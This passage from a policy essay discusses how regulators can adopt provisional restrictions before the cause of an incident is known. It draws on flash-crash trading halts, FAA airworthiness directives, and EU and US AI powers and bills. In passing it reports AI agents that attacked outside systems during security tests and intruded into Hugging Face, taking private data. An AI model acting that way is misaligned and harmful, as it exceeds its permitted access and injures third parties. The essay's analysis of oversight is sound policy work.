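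Research may eventually establish some unproven causes, but a regulator who postpones a decision about one incident could wait years for it. If a log is gone, as in the Camry, or if the question is what a person would have done without a chatbot, future research may never recover the answer. Before agreeing to wait, a regulator should ask the company which experiment or record would settle the matter, how long it would take, and who would be allowed to see the result. If nobody can name such an experiment or record, there is little reason to expect the cause to be clearer in three months.

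## Whether temporary measures stay temporary

A company that may not find the cause of an incident has more reason to act early, and early action is easier to defend if the company can reverse it. A provisional measure is a restriction that a company or regulator adopts before it knows the cause, with a set date or condition for review. The measure stays provisional only if someone lifts it once the reason for it no longer applies.

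### What it is worth to be able to stop

In the running example, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its suspicion about its agents' training is right. It can isolate its test computers now, for €20 million a year, or wait three months for an investigation that is certain to succeed. Isolating them now, and stopping if the suspicion proves wrong, is worth €32 million, compared with €27 million for waiting.

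Acting early has an advantage of only €5 million. If it brings more than €5 million in costs that the company can't recover, such as the permanent loss of customers during the disruption, waiting is better. Other costs, such as new equipment, are wasted only if the suspicion is wrong, because the company would have to buy the equipment anyway if the flaw were real. There is an 80% chance of wasting that money, so the limit for such costs is €5 million / 0.8, or €6.25 million.

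These figures assume that the company stops on time. If it keeps paying for a useless measure for the rest of the year, acting early is worth only €20 million. Let *r* be the chance that it stops on time. Acting early is then worth 20 + 12 × *r* million euros, which is more than €27 million only if *r* is above 7/12, or about 58%. If a useless measure would stay in place for five years instead of one, *r* has to be above about 93%. A regulator that rarely lifts its temporary restrictions therefore has a much weaker case for adopting them early.

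### Trading halts after the flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and recovered much of the loss before the market closed. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and nobody knew at the time what had caused the fall.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed a rule on 18 May and approved it on 10 June. If the price of a share in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to pause trading in that share for five minutes. City AM's *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* called the crash "still-unexplained" in reporting the approval.

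The SEC wanted the halts to attract new buyers and sellers and give them time to find a reasonable price, according to CNNMoney's *SEC OKs 'flash crash' fix* (2010). That could help whatever caused the fall, whether a typing error, a faulty program or a fraud. But critics worried that investors stuck in a losing position would be even more eager to sell when trading resumed, according to FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options*.

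The official report appeared on 30 September, almost four months after the SEC approved the halts. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator traced the fall to an investment fund's automated order to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. The market was already nervous, and fast computerised traders passed the contracts among themselves instead of absorbing them. The exchange that handled the order disputed its importance. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but many economists doubt that his orders mattered much.

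The report did contain a good argument for halts. The price of the futures had stopped falling after the exchange's system automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. This was a single case, but it suggested that a pause could work even if nobody knew why the price was falling.

The halts began as a pilot due to end on 10 December 2010, HousingWire reported. In September 2010 the SEC (2010) expanded them to the Russell 1000, a broader index, and to some exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares. It then let the exchanges extend the pilot several times, so the halts lasted much longer than first planned.

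ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012) describes the replacement, "limit up-limit down", which the SEC approved on 31 May 2012. Under the old rule, a trade at an absurd price could go through before it triggered a halt. The new rule prevents trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes, and pauses trading only if the price stays stuck at the edge of the band. Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* notes that this too was a pilot, planned for one year. The pilot started in April 2013, and the SEC made the rule permanent in April 2019.

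Some of this was based on evidence. The first halt under the 2010 pilot, in shares of the Washington Post Company, came from mistaken trades that the exchange later cancelled, and the new bands dealt with that problem. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the market's opening set off 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. The halts made some funds harder to price, so the exchanges changed how trading restarts after a halt. By 2019 the SEC knew a good deal about how the bands worked under stress.

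The timetable looks more like inertia. A one-year pilot took six years to become a permanent rule, and the SEC had not said in advance what result would end the pilot. It also could not compare the market with one that had no price bands, because the bands covered nearly every listed share. The evidence justified improving the trading halts and probably keeping them, but it came from observing the halts in operation and had little to do with the argument about what happened on 6 May 2010.

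### Airworthiness directives

Airworthiness directives are a standard tool that aviation regulators use to act before they have a final answer. Each directive is a legally binding order to inspect, repair or limit the use of a type of aircraft, engine or part. The FAA issues them in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does so in the EU. Other countries usually adopt the directives of the authority that approved the design.

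Before it issues an order, the FAA has to find that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products of the same design are likely to have or develop it. It does not have to explain why the condition arose. If bolts of one type keep cracking, the FAA can order airlines to inspect them every month while engineers work out whether the metal, the design or the maintenance is to blame.

The FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comments before it issues a final rule. If the danger is urgent, it can issue the rule first and take comments afterwards, or send an emergency directive straight to the aircraft's owners. When the manufacturer is still working on a lasting repair, the FAA often labels the directive "interim action" and says it may issue another rule later.

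The FAA revises a directive to make small corrections, replaces it with a new one to add requirements, and withdraws it if the unsafe condition no longer exists. Many directives name a repair that ends the need for repeated inspections. An airline can use a different solution if the FAA agrees that it is safe enough.

A directive stays in force by default, even if it is labeled interim. In November 2018, the FAA issued an interim emergency directive on the Boeing 737 MAX that told pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor. The FAA did not replace it until November 2020, after a second crash and a 20-month grounding. That directive was too weak to stay in place for so long. One that is too strict can also last too long, because in both cases no date forces anyone to review it.

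The grounding of the Boeing 787 went better. The emergency directive of January 2013 grounded American 787s until their operators modified the batteries in a way the FAA had approved. That gave Boeing a condition to meet and a strong reason to meet it, and the FAA replaced the directive about three months later.

An AI regulator could borrow the FAA's two findings. The harder one to make would be that the same fault is likely in other products, because developers replace their models every few months and train them in different ways. Simulations like Anthropic's, in which two newer models also misbehaved but less often than Claude Mythos 5, might help a regulator find out. An order covering only Mythos 5 would have missed this weaker form of the problem, and an order covering every future model would have needed a provision for ending it.

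### What makes a review real

An end date is the simplest safeguard, but the one for the American trading halts was repeatedly pushed back. The European Commission's guidance on precaution sets no end date, which is also a weakness. A review is more likely to lead to a decision if the original order specifies an end date, the question to be answered, who must answer it, and what happens if nobody does.

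Suppose a regulator had restricted Anthropic's security tests in late July 2026. It could have set an end date of 31 October and required Anthropic to give its models and records to an outside evaluator. The evaluator would have had to publish, by the middle of October, whether the models still attacked outside systems when they had clear signs that those systems were real. A vaguer question, such as whether the models were safe, would have allowed any answer. The evaluator could have answered the more specific question even if nobody ever learned what caused the behaviour.

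The hardest choice is what happens to a restriction if nobody decides whether to keep it. If it lapses, a company gains by delaying the evidence. If it continues, a busy agency can leave it in place for years without defending it. Similarly, the American suspension of funding for dangerous pathogen research outlasted the White House's deadline for new rules.

The default should therefore depend on who is responsible for the delay. The restriction should continue if the company has withheld records or refused to let investigators run the model, and end if the company has handed over everything and the regulator has not decided. A court or another independent body would have to settle disputes about whether the company had cooperated.

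Renewing a temporary measure should also take some work. A regulator could be required to publish a new finding each time, with the evidence it has gathered since the last one. Otherwise it can renew the measure every few months by repeating its original suspicion, and the measure becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A regulator may still have good reason to make a provisional measure permanent, as the SEC probably had, but it should then justify the permanent rule by its costs and benefits.

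### Who can order changes at an AI company

The European Commission has the broadest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents. It can also test a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU. If a test raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn where this is "necessary and appropriate", a much vaguer standard. The Act sets no end date for any of these measures.

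The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October but has not yet used the stronger powers on either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission still said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. An investigation could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

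The doubt here is more about the law than the cause. The Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act covers what happened. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If they are wrong, the Commission might have no power over a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, in which an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

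#### American inquiries and informal pressure

According to Nguyen and colleagues, several American bodies are looking into the Hugging Face intrusion, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a Senate subcommittee, and several state attorneys general, some acting together and others alone. These bodies have very different powers. The subcommittee can demand documents and testimony but cannot order a company to change anything.

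The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can impose a long-lasting order on a company without proving why its models misbehaved, if it proves that the company's conduct was deceptive or unfair. Conduct is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the conduct's benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC need not wait for harm to occur, and a company that contained its tests poorly could be at fault whatever made its models misbehave. Many companies settle and accept an order without a trial. FTC orders normally expire after 20 years, which is close to permanent in AI.

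State attorneys general can ask a court for a temporary injunction. The judge usually considers whether the state is likely to win and whether waiting for a trial would allow irreparable harm. Such an injunction is fully provisional because it ends when the court decides the case, if not earlier. California, New York and Illinois also have laws on advanced AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do.

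The White House has relied on agreements. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments apply without proof that anything has gone wrong, but the accord gives the government no power to order a change if a company breaks them.

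The administration also exerts pressure less openly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, states that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, this is the most powerful control over AI now operating in the United States and the hardest to review. Companies cannot show that they have met unwritten criteria, and outsiders cannot tell whether a delay was based on evidence about the model.

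#### The bills in Congress

Three bills would give such decisions a legal basis, though none had become law by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules on expiry, at least in its July 2026 version (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding.

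Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company met them or the risk had passed. At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. The bill thus specifies an end date, a question to be answered, who must answer it and what happens by default. This procedure would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which might limit the informal practice that ARI describes.

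Under this bill, the secretary would have to find that a model posed a catastrophic risk, but would not have to explain why it was dangerous. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, so to stop them, the secretary would have had to argue that the next intrusion was imminent and could be far worse.

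The 45 days might also be too short. A provisional order issued against Anthropic on 23 July, the day it stopped its security tests, would have expired on 6 September. Anthropic published its alignment assessment three days later and still had no definitive root cause. But it had resumed the tests by the end of August, so it evidently thought it knew enough to do so. A short order can work if lifting it requires a working safeguard rather than a full explanation.

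The ordinary rules in the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) have no end date. The new regulator would review its requirements for companies' safety frameworks every year. Every two years, it would review the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, and publish its reasons. But in that second review it could only decide whether to raise the thresholds, so it could release developers from the law but not bring in smaller ones, even if their models had become dangerous.

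Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. This reverses the usual default, because a model would stay off the market until it was approved, even if the government had not shown that it was dangerous. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But approval before release would come too late to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

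The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that three House members published on 2 December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary could also issue emergency orders, which one sponsor describes as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

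The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. In the meantime, the secretary might be able to stop a model before there was an official standard it could meet to resume. The company and the government would then have to negotiate under pressure over what would allow it to resume. Congress could avoid this by requiring each emergency order to state its own condition for resuming, as the July version of FRONTIER does.

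An older proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would instead give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers to order companies to act against systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

| Power | Status in early December 2026 | What somebody must show first | Does the measure expire? |
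|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | In force; assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to require mitigation; a breach of the rules, to impose a fine | No set end date |
| FTC order | Inquiry under way | A deceptive or unfair practice, unless the company settles | Normally after 20 years |
| Temporary injunction for a state | Several states investigating | Usually that the state is likely to win and the harm cannot wait | When the court decides the case, or earlier |
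| White House accord | Voluntary commitments in place | Nothing | Not an order |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Since revised; not law | Imminent catastrophic risk | After 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; renewable on a new finding |
| MONITOR Act | Announced; not law | The developer must obtain approval before release | The model stays unreleased until approved |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Serious and immediate danger, for an emergency order | The sponsors' announcement gives no end date |

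No power in the table requires anyone to prove why a model misbehaved. The American proposals are weakest for incidents of moderate size, because their emergency powers are for extreme danger and licensing applies only before release. After a break-in like the one in July, a regulator might want to stop one company from running one kind of test for six weeks, until an outsider had checked the barriers. That is a much smaller step than suspending a model, so Congress could reasonably allow it on much weaker evidence.
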